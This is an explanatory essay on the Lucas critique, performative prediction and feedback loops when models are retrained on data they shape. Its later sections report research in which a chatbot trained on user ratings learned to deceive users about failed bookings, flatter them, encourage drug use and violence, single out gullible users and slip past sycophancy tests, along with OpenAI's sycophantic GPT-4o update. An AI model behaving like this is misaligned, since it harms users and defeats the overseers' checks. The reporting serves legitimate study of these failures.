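The deep parameters may change with policy as well. Rust warns in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* that there may be no parameters truly independent of policy, and Heckman reports that economic data "have not yielded many stable structural parameters". Haavelmo had already described one way that preferences could change. A consumer may know exactly how much she would buy at each price, but after a price change she may see things differently from her new position, and her old plans then no longer describe her behavior.

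A more abstract objection is that Lucas's remedy is vulnerable to his own critique. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing this. If people are good at forecasting policy, they should also expect the government to change its rule sometimes, perhaps on the advice of economists. A simulation that switches from one rule to another as if both were permanent leaves out those expectations. This is a serious problem for a complete theory of policy, but it matters less when comparing two tax rules that are both likely to last for decades.

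### How often does the critique matter in practice?

Lucas showed that equations can change when policy does, but how much they change has to be measured from data. Carlo Favero and David Hendry reviewed the evidence in 1992. They favoured a test that finds times when a policy variable clearly began to behave differently, then checks whether the equation describing people's response changed too. If it didn't, people were not revising their decisions in the way Lucas described, or not by enough to matter. They concluded that the critique had little force in practice.

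Later reviews mostly agreed. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) combined the results of many studies and found that support for the critique "vanishes" once models with questionable specifications are discounted. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, accepts that economic models sometimes break down, but attributes this to large, unexpected shifts in the average levels of the things they predict. The 1970s are disputed. Inflation and unemployment rose together, as one would expect from the critique, but oil prices had also jumped. Heckman thinks the decade's supply shocks definitely disturbed the fitted equations, and calls the evidence that policy changes did so "at best mixed".

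However, the usual test may be too weak to find the effect. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001), Jesper Lindé simulated an economy in which people revised their decisions when policy changed, so the critique was true by construction. The test usually failed to detect this with as much data as economists normally have. The many negative results are therefore weaker evidence against the critique than they seem.

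Estrella and Fuhrer (2003), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested the remedy of building models on forward-looking behaviour. They found that some of these models were less stable across changes in monetary policy than older models that relied only on past data. A model that includes expectations but describes them badly has no advantage over a simple equation that fits well.

These findings are compatible with Lucas's argument. Many past changes in policy were small or unannounced, and Lucas himself expected people to learn of unannounced changes only gradually. An equation that kept predicting well after such changes can probably do so after another like them. But that gives a central bank little reason to rely on the equation when it plans a much larger change, such as tripling inflation.

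Some economists have recently tried to forecast the effects of a new rule without identifying anyone's preferences. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023), Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf observe that in many standard models, people care about the central bank's rule only because it affects the path of interest rates they expect. Past policy surprises provide evidence about different parts of that path. One may have raised rates immediately, while another led people to expect higher rates in two years. If economists have measured the effects of enough different surprises, they can combine the surprises to reproduce the path a new rule would create, and add up their effects.

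This is close to Marschak's method of linking a new policy to something that has already varied. It works only if responses are roughly proportional to the size of the surprise and the policy rule affects people only through the path they expect. The firms in Lucas's model don't meet the second condition, because a more erratic policy changes how they interpret a rise in their own price.

### Goodhart's law and forecasts that change their outcomes

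In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In that form, Goodhart's law is almost the same as the Lucas critique. Today people usually use the term Goodhart's law for the narrower idea that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. If a government judges schools by exam results, teachers may drill pupils for the exam, and the results will rise faster than the pupils' knowledge.

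The Lucas critique can apply even when a measure stays accurate. In the tax credit example, the equation fails although the investment figures still record investment correctly. Targets can also fail without anyone responding to them. An employer that hires the ten applicants with the highest test scores will choose some who were lucky on the day, so as a group they will be less able than their scores suggest.

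A forecast that changes its own outcome is a separate problem. The wheat growers reacted to the forecast the economist published, whereas Lucas's households react to a policy and may never learn that a forecast exists. The two problems occur together when a forecast determines the policy, as in the pandemic example.

### Deploying a model as a change of policy

Deploying a machine learning model is a change of policy. Suppose a bank trains a model on loans that its staff approved and priced, then lets the model approve and price new ones. The training data describe how borrowers behaved under the staff's policy. Lucas's θ(λ) describes how people behave under each policy rule. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar function, the distribution map, which gives the data that would result from deploying each possible model. The map covers every reason the data might change, including reasons that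 don't involve expectations.

Haavelmo's warning about the banks' interest rates also applies to the credit model. Suppose the staff always required a guarantor from applicants with unstable incomes, and these loans did well because the guarantors paid when the borrowers couldn't. If the bank's records omit guarantors, the model learns to associate unstable income with repayment. When the bank stops asking for guarantors and relies on the model, loans to these applicants start to fail, even if the borrowers have never heard of the model or changed their habits. The higher interest rate that follows a bad score also makes default more likely, whatever the borrower believes about the bank.

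Expectations matter when people adapt to the rule itself. An applicant who hears that the bank rewards low card balances may pay off a card just before applying, then borrow on it again. On a video service, most viewers probably react to the videos they see without thinking much about how the service chose them. People who make videos for a living are more like Lucas's firms, because they have a strong reason to work out what the algorithm promotes. If the service starts favouring longer videos, some of them will make longer videos, and the old data on how viewers respond to length will come from a different set of videos than the one viewers now see.

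Keeping the rule secret makes it harder to exploit, but by Lucas's reasoning it also makes applicants' responses harder to predict. An applicant who doesn't know the rule will act on a guess about it, so the bank has to predict that guess to predict what the applicant will do. The bank's records of how applicants responded to one secret rule may be a poor guide to how they'll respond to the next.

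Unlike central banks, software companies can try a new rule on some of their users before adopting it for everyone. This gives them the direct experience that, on Marschak's account, makes a theory of behaviour unnecessary. But if a video service tries a rule on 1% of viewers, video makers have little reason to change what they make, so the trial can miss how they would respond if the rule applied to all viewers.

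## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has shaped?

A bank whose lending model has changed how its customers behave can retrain the model on the newest loans. But the new model leads to new interest rates, which change the data again, and the bank can't be sure this process will end, however many times it retrains. Perdomo and colleagues built the framework that researchers now use to work out under what conditions the process ends and how good the final model is.

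### A map from models to data

In this framework, θ stands for the model's settings, such as the weight it gives an applicant's income. (Lucas used the same letter for people's behaviour.) Each case z consists of the known facts x and the outcome y. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on that case, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The distribution map D gives the data distribution D(θ) that results from deploying a model with settings θ.

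A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ),

where E means the average. The model appears twice in this formula, because changing it changes both the forecasts and the cases they are about.

The performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A performatively stable model produces data on which no other model would have a lower average loss, so retraining on those data would return the same model.

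Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that stability is much easier to check than optimality. A developer can check stability by collecting data under the current model, retraining, and seeing whether the model changes. Checking optimality would require knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would produce, and those data don't exist until someone deploys that model.

Sensitivity, written ε, limits how strongly the data respond to changes in the model. If two models' settings are a distance d apart, the data distributions they produce can differ by at most εd. This difference is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance the cases in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If a small change in the settings turns 2% of outcomes from 0 into 1 and changes nothing else, the distance is 0.02.

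In the basic framework, deploying the same model always produces the same data, regardless of when it is deployed or which models came before it.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a feature x, which is either +1 or −1. The model's forecast for the chance of heads is ½ + θx, and the true chance is

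½ + μx + εθx.

Here μ is the feature's own effect on the coin and ε is the influence of the forecast. Suppose both are 0.2.

A forecaster who ignores the influence sets θ to 0.2, the feature's own effect. Retraining sets θ to whatever fits the latest tosses, which is 0.2 + 0.2 × the current θ. Starting from 0, repeated retraining gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues calculate the optimal value as μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.333 here. The table compares the three models when the feature is +1.

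| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has a lower error than the stable model, even though its estimate of the chance of heads is off by nearly seven percentage points and the stable model's is exactly right.

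Exaggeration pays because a confident forecast makes this coin more predictable. If the forecast is q and the actual chance is p, the average squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term is the coin's own unpredictability, which is greatest at p = ½ and zero when the result is certain. The second is the penalty for a wrong forecast, which is zero for the stable model. Raising θ from 0.25 by a small amount h raises the actual chance of heads by 0.2h, which reduces the unpredictability by about 0.1h. The forecast is then too high by 0.8h, which adds a penalty of 0.64h². When h is 0.01, the first term falls by about 0.001 and the second rises by only 0.000064. As h increases, the penalty grows faster than the gain, and the sum of the two terms is lowest at h = 1/12, where θ is 0.333.

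Retraining would undo this gain. Where the optimal model forecast 83.3% heads, only 76.7% of the recorded outcomes are heads, so a developer would rightly conclude that it was overconfident. Retraining on those records lowers θ to 0.267. A second round lowers it to 0.253, and further rounds bring it closer to 0.25.

The stable and optimal models coincide if the forecast shifts the outcome without making it more or less predictable. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a route that attracts fewer drivers when the app forecasts a longer trip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trip takes 30 minutes on a dry day, that rain would add 10 minutes, and that each minute forecast above 30 deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by a quarter of a minute. If the app ignores its influence and forecasts 40 minutes on a rainy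 day, the trip takes 37.5. If it forecasts 38, the trip takes 38, so the forecast is both stable and optimal because its error is zero.

### When retraining settles down

Retraining settled quickly in the coin example because the forecast had a weak influence on the coin. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this holds generally if

ε < γ/β,

where γ and β describe the loss. The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the slope of the loss changes for each unit of change in the settings. If γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best setting. The smoothness β is the most by which the slope can change for each unit of change in the data. If the condition holds, exactly one stable model exists, and repeated retraining approaches it from any starting point.

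The proof compares what happens after deploying two different models, a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd. The slope of the average loss, at any given setting, therefore differs by at most βεd between the two sets of data. At the best setting for the first set, the slope is zero, so for the second set the slope there is at most βεd. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the best setting for the second set must lie within βεd/γ. If G(θ) is the model that retraining returns after θ has been in use, then

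‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖

for any two models θ and φ, where the double bars mean distance.

When the ratio εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining brings any two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, and repeated retraining leads to it. Convergence is faster when the ratio is smaller. If it is 0.5, seven retrainings remove 99% of the initial distance to the stable model, but if it is 0.9, that takes 44.

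Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use an example simple enough to follow by hand. A forecaster estimates the average of some quantity, and publishing the estimate moves that average to 10 + e × the estimate. With squared error, retraining sets the estimate to the latest average, so

next estimate = 10 + e × current estimate.

The loss has β = γ, so the theorem requires e to be between −1 and 1. The forecast reinforces itself when e is positive, and people react against it when e is negative. The table starts from a forecast of 10, which would be correct if the forecast had no influence.

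| Retrainings | e = 0.5 | e = −0.5 | e = 1.2 | e = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 22 | −2 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 36.4 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 53.7 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 19.4 | 6.9 | 74.4 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 321.5 | 38.3 |
| Stable estimate | 20 | 6.7 | −50 | 4.5 |

When e is 0.5, the estimate climbs toward 20, and at −0.5 it swings above and below its stable value by less each time. At 1.2 it grows without limit, and at −1.2 the swings keep widening. A stable estimate exists in all four columns, but in the last two, retraining moves the estimate away from it. When e is exactly 1, no stable estimate exists and each retraining adds 10. When e is −1, the estimate alternates between 10 and 0 forever.

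Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that retrains a credit model on 18,357 real loan records. Applicants could alter three of the ten recorded facts, including how many credit lines they had open, to get a better score, but this did not change whether they repaid. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could alter little, and failed to settle when they could alter a lot. The theorem's condition held at only one of the levels of influence the researchers tried. When they replaced full retraining with small adjustments to the model, the simulation never met the stricter condition they had proved for that method, yet the model still settled at the lower levels. A bank's model may therefore settle even when the theorem's condition fails, because the condition covers the worst possible response of a given strength, and these applicants responded more mildly.

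### How far a stable model is from the best one

A second theorem limits how far the parameters of any stable model can be from those of any optimal one. If the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, the distance is at most 2Lε/γ.

To prove the theorem, let d be the distance between the stable model and the optimal one. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher by at least γd²/2, because of the curvature of the loss. The optimal model can have the lower performative risk only if deploying it shifts the data enough to offset this difference. The data shift by at most εd, which can reduce the loss by at most Lεd. So γd²/2 can't exceed Lεd, and d can't exceed 2Lε/γ.

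The strength of the guarantee depends on these constants. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, the bound allows a gap of 0.4, and the actual gap is 0.083. When the model strongly influences the data or the loss has little curvature, the bound can exceed the whole range of possible settings, and a stable model can even have the highest risk of any possible model.

A developer might instead search for the optimal model directly, by making small changes and keeping those that reduce the performative risk, but this can also fail. Perdomo and colleagues show that even when retraining would converge, the graph of performative risk can be shaped like a hill, with a low point at each end of the permitted range. Small improvements then lead to the end on the starting point's side of the peak, even if the other end is lower.

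### When the influence is strong

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes the limits on influence in these theorems as "necessary in theory, yet patently false in practice". Much of the work since 2020 has tried to relax these limits.

If the loss has no curvature, retraining may never settle, even when the model has little influence on its data. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is y × θ, the setting θ must lie between −1 and 1, and deployment makes the outcome y equal to εθ, where ε is positive. If θ starts at 0.5, the outcome is positive, so retraining chooses −1. That makes the outcome negative, so the next retraining chooses 1, and the model keeps alternating between the two. This happens however small ε is, because a straight-line loss is always lowest at one end of the range.

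Developers can add curvature through regularisation, a penalty on large settings. If they add γθ²/2 to the loss in this example, the best response becomes −εθ/γ, and the jumping dies away as long as ε is smaller than γ. This matters in practice because the two most common losses, squared error and log loss, generally aren't strongly convex without a penalty. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a penalty heavy enough to overcome strong influence can also remove the stable models that were worth finding.

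When retraining fails, another method might still find a stable model. In the column for e = 1.2, simple algebra gives −50. But Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once the ratio εβ/γ rises slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by changing strategy alone. They consider a fast general method for either problem unlikely. The difficulty remains even with squared error and data that shift in proportion to the model's settings, if there are many settings and each must stay between 0 and 1.

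Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. In their method, the developer keeps every model from a long series of retrainings and picks one at random for each new case. They prove that this mixture becomes stable however the data respond, even if the response jumps. The retraining method must have "no regret", meaning that its average loss over time is no higher than that of the best single model chosen with hindsight on the same data. The mixture produces the same data on average as the series of models did, so no single model would do better than the mixture on that data.

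In the pandemic example, a wave of infections (counted as 1) comes only if the forecast is at most ½; otherwise there is no wave (counted as 0). A developer who retrains only on the latest outcome alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0. A developer who starts with a forecast of 0 and retrains on the whole history publishes 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on, approaching ½. Each forecast is still far from the outcome, but the mixture of forecasts is stable because no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on the same outcomes.

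Over T rounds, the mixture's remaining disadvantage against the best replacement shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T if the loss is strongly convex, and more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T, if it is only convex.

Farina and Perdomo see this result as explaining why common training methods don't produce runaway feedback loops. That seems too strong, because they assume that the settings stay within a fixed range. If the estimate that ran away at e = 1.2 is confined to between −100 and 100, retraining carries it to 100, where the outcomes average 130. The estimate is then 30 too low, and it is stable only because the limit rules out every estimate that would fit those outcomes better.

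Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more specific about where retraining leads. His example is a video service that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with the highest predictions more prominently. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality, which the model can't affect, and partly on the prediction:

watch time = quality + b × prediction.

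If b is above 1, ordinary retraining runs away. With a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, retraining gives

next prediction = (quality + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ),

which settles whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

Suppose two videos have qualities of 10 and 5 minutes, b is 1.2 and δ is 1. The predictions settle at 12.5 and 6.25 minutes, while visitors actually watch for 25 and 12.5. Each prediction is half the actual watch time, but the better video still ranks first. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the ranking by quality even when the model's influence is much larger than that of quality.

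This conclusion holds only if the display boosts every video in the same proportion. Hardt's equations also cover the case where b varies between videos, but the ranking is then no longer guaranteed. If the weaker video has an eye-catching thumbnail, so that prominence helps it more and its b is 1.7, its prediction settles at 5/(2 − 1.7), or about 16.7 minutes. It then ranks above the better video, and further retraining doesn't change that.

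None of these results fully covers deep neural networks, which most large services use. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its settings, and two networks with very different settings can make the same predictions, so the distance between settings is a poor measure of how differently people will respond. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023), which Farina and Perdomo mention, starts from a different condition on how the data respond. The no-regret methods that Farina and Perdomo use depend on convex losses. Hardt avoids the settings in his main results by treating a model as a list of predictions, one for every possible case, and assuming that retraining finds the best list. A very large network with plenty of data may come close to the best list, but nobody can assume that it does for rare cases, where data are scarce.

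### Memory, rival models and applicants who game the score

What people listen to on a music service today depends on the current model and on months of earlier playlists. In 2022, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj proposed a simple version of this dependence on the past, which Farina and Perdomo describe. In each round, the data move only part of the way from their old distribution towards the one that the current model would eventually produce. Brown and co-authors proved that retraining still reaches a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

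Memory can calm one kind of feedback and hide another. Suppose the data move 30% of the way each round, and the developer retrains after every round. The estimate in the earlier table then follows

next = 0.7 × current + 0.3 × (10 + e × current).

Each round now multiplies the distance to the stable estimate by 0.7 + 0.3e. At e = −1.2 the multiplier is 0.34, so the estimate stops swinging and settles at 4.5. At e = 1.2 it is 1.06, so the estimate still runs away, but the distance grows by 6% a round instead of 20%. A developer could easily mistake this slower growth for an outside trend. In a world without memory, developers can get the same damping by moving the model only 30% of the way towards each newly trained version, but this doesn't stop the runaway either.

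Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to data that can depend in any way on the whole history of models. In this setting, the guarantee is that no single model would have had a lower loss on the data that appeared. It doesn't account for the different tastes listeners might have developed if the service had used another model all along.

Models that affect the same outcome can also destabilize one another. Suppose two navigation apps forecast the delay on the same road, and drivers' reactions make the delay equal to 10 minutes minus 0.6 times the sum of the two forecasts. If one app retrains while the other's forecast stays fixed, its error shrinks by 40% each time and its forecast settles, so developers who tested their own app alone would find nothing wrong. If both apps retrain at once from a forecast of 5 minutes, both forecasts go to 4, 5.2, 3.76 and then 5.49 minutes, swinging further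 each time.

In 2023, Narang and colleagues gave a condition under which simultaneous retraining converges. As Farina and Perdomo report it, each company has its own ratio εβ/γ, and the squares of these ratios must add up to less than 1. If every company's ratio is 0.3, the condition holds for at most eleven companies. Farina and Perdomo's own result covers any number of companies, as long as each uses a no-regret method, but again only for a random choice among past models. In the navigation example, both apps would use their forecasts from the same past round, chosen at random.

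Retraining on limited data is never exact, and feedback magnifies the errors. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) considers many models that retrain together, with each round reducing their distance from equilibrium to a fraction α of the previous distance. If each retraining misses its target by at most η, the models eventually come within η/(1 − α) of the equilibrium. The final error can therefore be as large as 2η when α = 0.5 and 10η when α = 0.9.

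Applicants who deliberately change their records to get a better decision create a further problem, which researchers call strategic classification. In the standard model, applicants know the rule and change their records whenever the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. If a small change in the rule leads to a small change in behaviour, the convergence theorem applies. But if the bank approves everyone above a cut-off, a small change in the cut-off can make many applicants act differently, and it matters whether all applicants game the score or only some do.

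Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that each applicant's honest score equals their percentage chance of repaying. The bank wants to approve everyone whose chance is at least 50%. Applicants can add up to 10 points to their scores, and they add just enough to pass if they can. A cut-off of 60 is then stable. Applicants with honest scores from 50 to 60 all raise them to 60, and everyone still below the cut-off has a chance under 50%, so the bank has no reason to change it.

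Now suppose that only half of the applicants game their scores. At a cut-off of 60, the bank sees honest people with scores in the 50s worth approving, so it lowers the cut-off to 50. Gamers with honest scores in the 40s then raise them to exactly 50, and most of the people at that score are bad risks. The bank does better by moving the cut-off just above 50, but the gamers raise their scores to match. The bank keeps raising the cut-off until, a little above 54, it is rejecting so many honest applicants that it would do better to return to 50. The cycle then begins again. No cut-off is stable, even though fewer applicants now game their scores.

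### How often to deploy

A developer who receives new data every day can update a model without deploying the new version, and only deployment changes the data. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two policies. Under "greedy deploy", the developer updates the model after each new case and deploys it immediately. Under "lazy deploy", the developer makes many updates before each deployment, and waits longer each time.

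Both policies reach the stable model if ε is below γ/β, but they differ in how many deployments and cases they need. Under greedy deploy, reducing the expected squared distance to the stable model by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many deployments and ten times as many cases. Under lazy deploy, if the number of cases collected before each deployment grows with the square of the number of deployments so far, the same improvement takes about three times as many deployments but about 32 times as many cases.

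The better policy also depends on the strength of the influence. Under greedy deploy, the feedback weakens the pull towards the stable model from γ to γ − εβ, which is close to zero near the threshold. A lazy developer's private updates avoid this weakening because the data don't change between deployments. In simulations of the estimate in the table, greedy deploy did better when the influence was weak and lazy deploy did better when it was strong. In the credit simulation, where the influence was far above the theorem's limit, lazy deploy was clearly better, and waiting longer between deployments improved it further.

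The number of deployments can stay small even with a lot of data. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) analyses a method that discards the models from the early rounds and averages the later ones. With 100,000 cases in total, its formulas give 35 rounds of 2,857 cases each when the ratio ρ = εβ/γ is 0.5, and 221 rounds of 452 cases each when ρ is 0.9. The expected distance from the stable model is proportional to 1/((1 − ρ)√n), ignoring slowly growing factors, where n is the number of cases. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes this distance about five times as large, and the developer needs about 25 times as much data to make up for it.

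These calculations cover the number of cases and deployments, but not the time people take to respond. A video service can see within hours how viewers react to a new model, at least in what they click, but a bank that makes three-year loans needs three years to see how a full set of them turns out. At a ratio of 0.5, it takes seven retrainings to cut a model's distance from stability to less than 1% of what it was. That would take the bank 21 years, and by then the economy would have changed its borrowers far more than the model had.

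## When does training reward a model for changing people?

The coin model that exaggerated its forecasts had the lowest error because it made the coin more predictable. A video service could make its viewers more predictable too. It can predict their clicks better by finding out what they like, or by showing them so much of one kind of video that they come to like little else, and its accuracy figures may look the same either way.

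### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two kinds of gain with a short identity. Suppose a service replaces model φ with model θ, and write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of θ on the data that φ produced. The performative risk of the new model is Risk(θ, D(θ)). Adding and subtracting Risk(θ, D(φ)) gives

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the bracket is the new model's error on current data, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is the change in that error caused by shifting the data, and making it negative is steering.

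The table applies this to the coin from the last section, where θ was 0.2 for the model that ignored its influence, 0.25 for the stable model and 0.333 for the optimal one.

| Change of model | Old error | Change from learning | Change from steering | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.25 | 0.1940 | −0.0015 | −0.0050 | 0.1875 |
| 0.25 to 0.333 | 0.1875 | +0.0069 | −0.0111 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's advantage over the stable one comes entirely from steering. The move from 0.2 to 0.25 is more surprising, because ordinary retraining produces it. Each retraining only fits the latest tosses, yet steering accounts for more than three quarters of the fall in error. A model can therefore gain from steering even if nothing in its training favoured steering.

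A developer who knows only that the error fell from 0.1940 to 0.1875 can't tell how much of the gain came from learning. To find out, the developer has to score the new model on data collected under the old one. This is easy for a coin, but a video service's old records include clicks only on the videos that the old model displayed. Viewers' tastes may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the model.

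How much a firm can gain by steering people depends on how far it can move them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's performative power as the largest change in participants, on average, that it can cause by changing its algorithm. Under certain conditions, the model that best fits current data is worse than the model that is optimal once people's reactions are counted by at most this power times a constant that depends on the loss. Like a small farm that must accept the market price, a firm with no performative power can gain only by learning, not by steering.

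### Incentives that ordinary training misses

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ask when training would teach a model to steer people. They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the model's score. The incentive is revealed to the model if, with enough capacity and training, the model would learn the behaviour more often than by chance. The model pursues the incentive if it does behave that way.

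Suppose a news service uses a model to predict what readers will click, and some readers are easier to predict than others. Driving the difficult readers away would make the model more accurate, which creates an incentive to do so. If each training step depends only on the current click, and not on who returns tomorrow, the incentive stays hidden, meaning that training doesn't reward the model for acting on it. The service may reveal the incentive by choosing between models based on next month's accuracy. Even then, the chosen model may not drive readers away, because targeting the right ones may be too hard to learn. Good behaviour under one training procedure is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour under another, even if both use the same measure of accuracy.

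Krueger and colleagues built a supervised test simple enough that a model should pursue any incentive its training reveals. The model predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first, the second will be exactly 0 in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Always predicting 0 then gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to the error but removes the second number's error of 1 from the next round, so the total falls to about 1.25.

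Models trained by ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its current error, almost never exploited this. A prediction above 0.5 raises the current round's error, so each adjustment pushes the prediction back towards 0.

Population-based training trains many copies of the model at once. At set intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. A copy that happens to predict above 0.5 has a low error in the next round, so the outer loop may duplicate it. Models trained this way with large populations often failed the test. Failures became more common with shorter intervals, because selection happened more often, and with larger populations, because there were more unusual copies to select from.

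Training can also reveal an incentive without an outer loop. In another test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. The program should count only its current reward, so it should always defect. It learned through Q-learning, which here estimates the value of each action from the average reward that followed it. In 10 of 30 runs, the program learned to cooperate most of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, when rewards were higher, and this raised its estimate of the value of cooperating. These failures occurred only with a particular starting point. Without it, the program always learned to defect.

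As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner does worse in one round to make the next one easier, another learner gets the benefit, so the outer loop should no longer favour the first. This cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, and all 30 Q-learning runs passed. The main exception was a population of only 10 learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

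The remedy, rotating the learners, failed in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. By design, readers became more interested in whatever kind of article the service put at the top, and those who liked what they saw came back more often. Twenty learners predicted clicks, and the outer loop selected the most accurate every ten steps. Over 20 trials, this improved accuracy faster than ordinary training did, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Among equally accurate models, the outer loop caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. Rotation did not noticeably reduce the change. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the learners' audiences become increasingly different, so a model that suits one audience may not suit the next.

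They call this simulation extremely crude, and its readers changed because the rules made them change. Field experiments are needed to measure how much real feeds change people. But companies run something like an outer loop when they choose between versions of a product by how users respond. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the models behind Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, Meta tested eight new models on random groups of users for seven days each. Seven of the models raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth.

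Users may talk to a chatbot more because it has become better company or because they have grown attached to it, and an engagement figure doesn't distinguish between the two. Meta's main training reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. Meta also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but in the end used them only to select training examples. According to Nie and colleagues, the use of such signals in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards, is an open research question.

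### Rewarding a chatbot for its users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when users' ratings are the reward. They had a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to users simulated by other language models. Training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then began another round of conversations.

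Some simulated users wanted support with a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Others wanted help booking a ticket, advice on whether to try something harmful, or answers to political questions. The original model had safety training and mostly behaved well, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and violence, and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. It had already often agreed with users' political views, and it began to agree with even the most extreme ones.

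In some of these cases, the model learned to satisfy wishes that users already had. A user who wants encouragement to take drugs, for example, has that wish before the conversation starts. In the advice conversations, however, users were undecided, and those who went on to do the harmful thing had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Training therefore did reward the model for changing people in these conversations, although Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up is unrealistic.

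The researchers then repeated the support conversations with a population in which most users gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from their background descriptions. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the descriptions didn't include these users' gullibility.

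Adding safety examples did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. Instead, the model learned to avoid complaints about missing tickets by talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

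Monitoring also had gaps. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, and a test for toxic language often gave the trained model about the same score as the original. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the two models scored the same. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not reduce the harm in the support conversations. Another language model could spot blatant cases in the training conversations but often missed subtle ones.

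No real people took part in these experiments, so the results can't show how many would reward such replies. The 2% result makes that question less important, because on a service with 100 million users, a susceptible 2% would be 2 million people. But the model could pick those people out only if the service gave it enough information about its users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its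 main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

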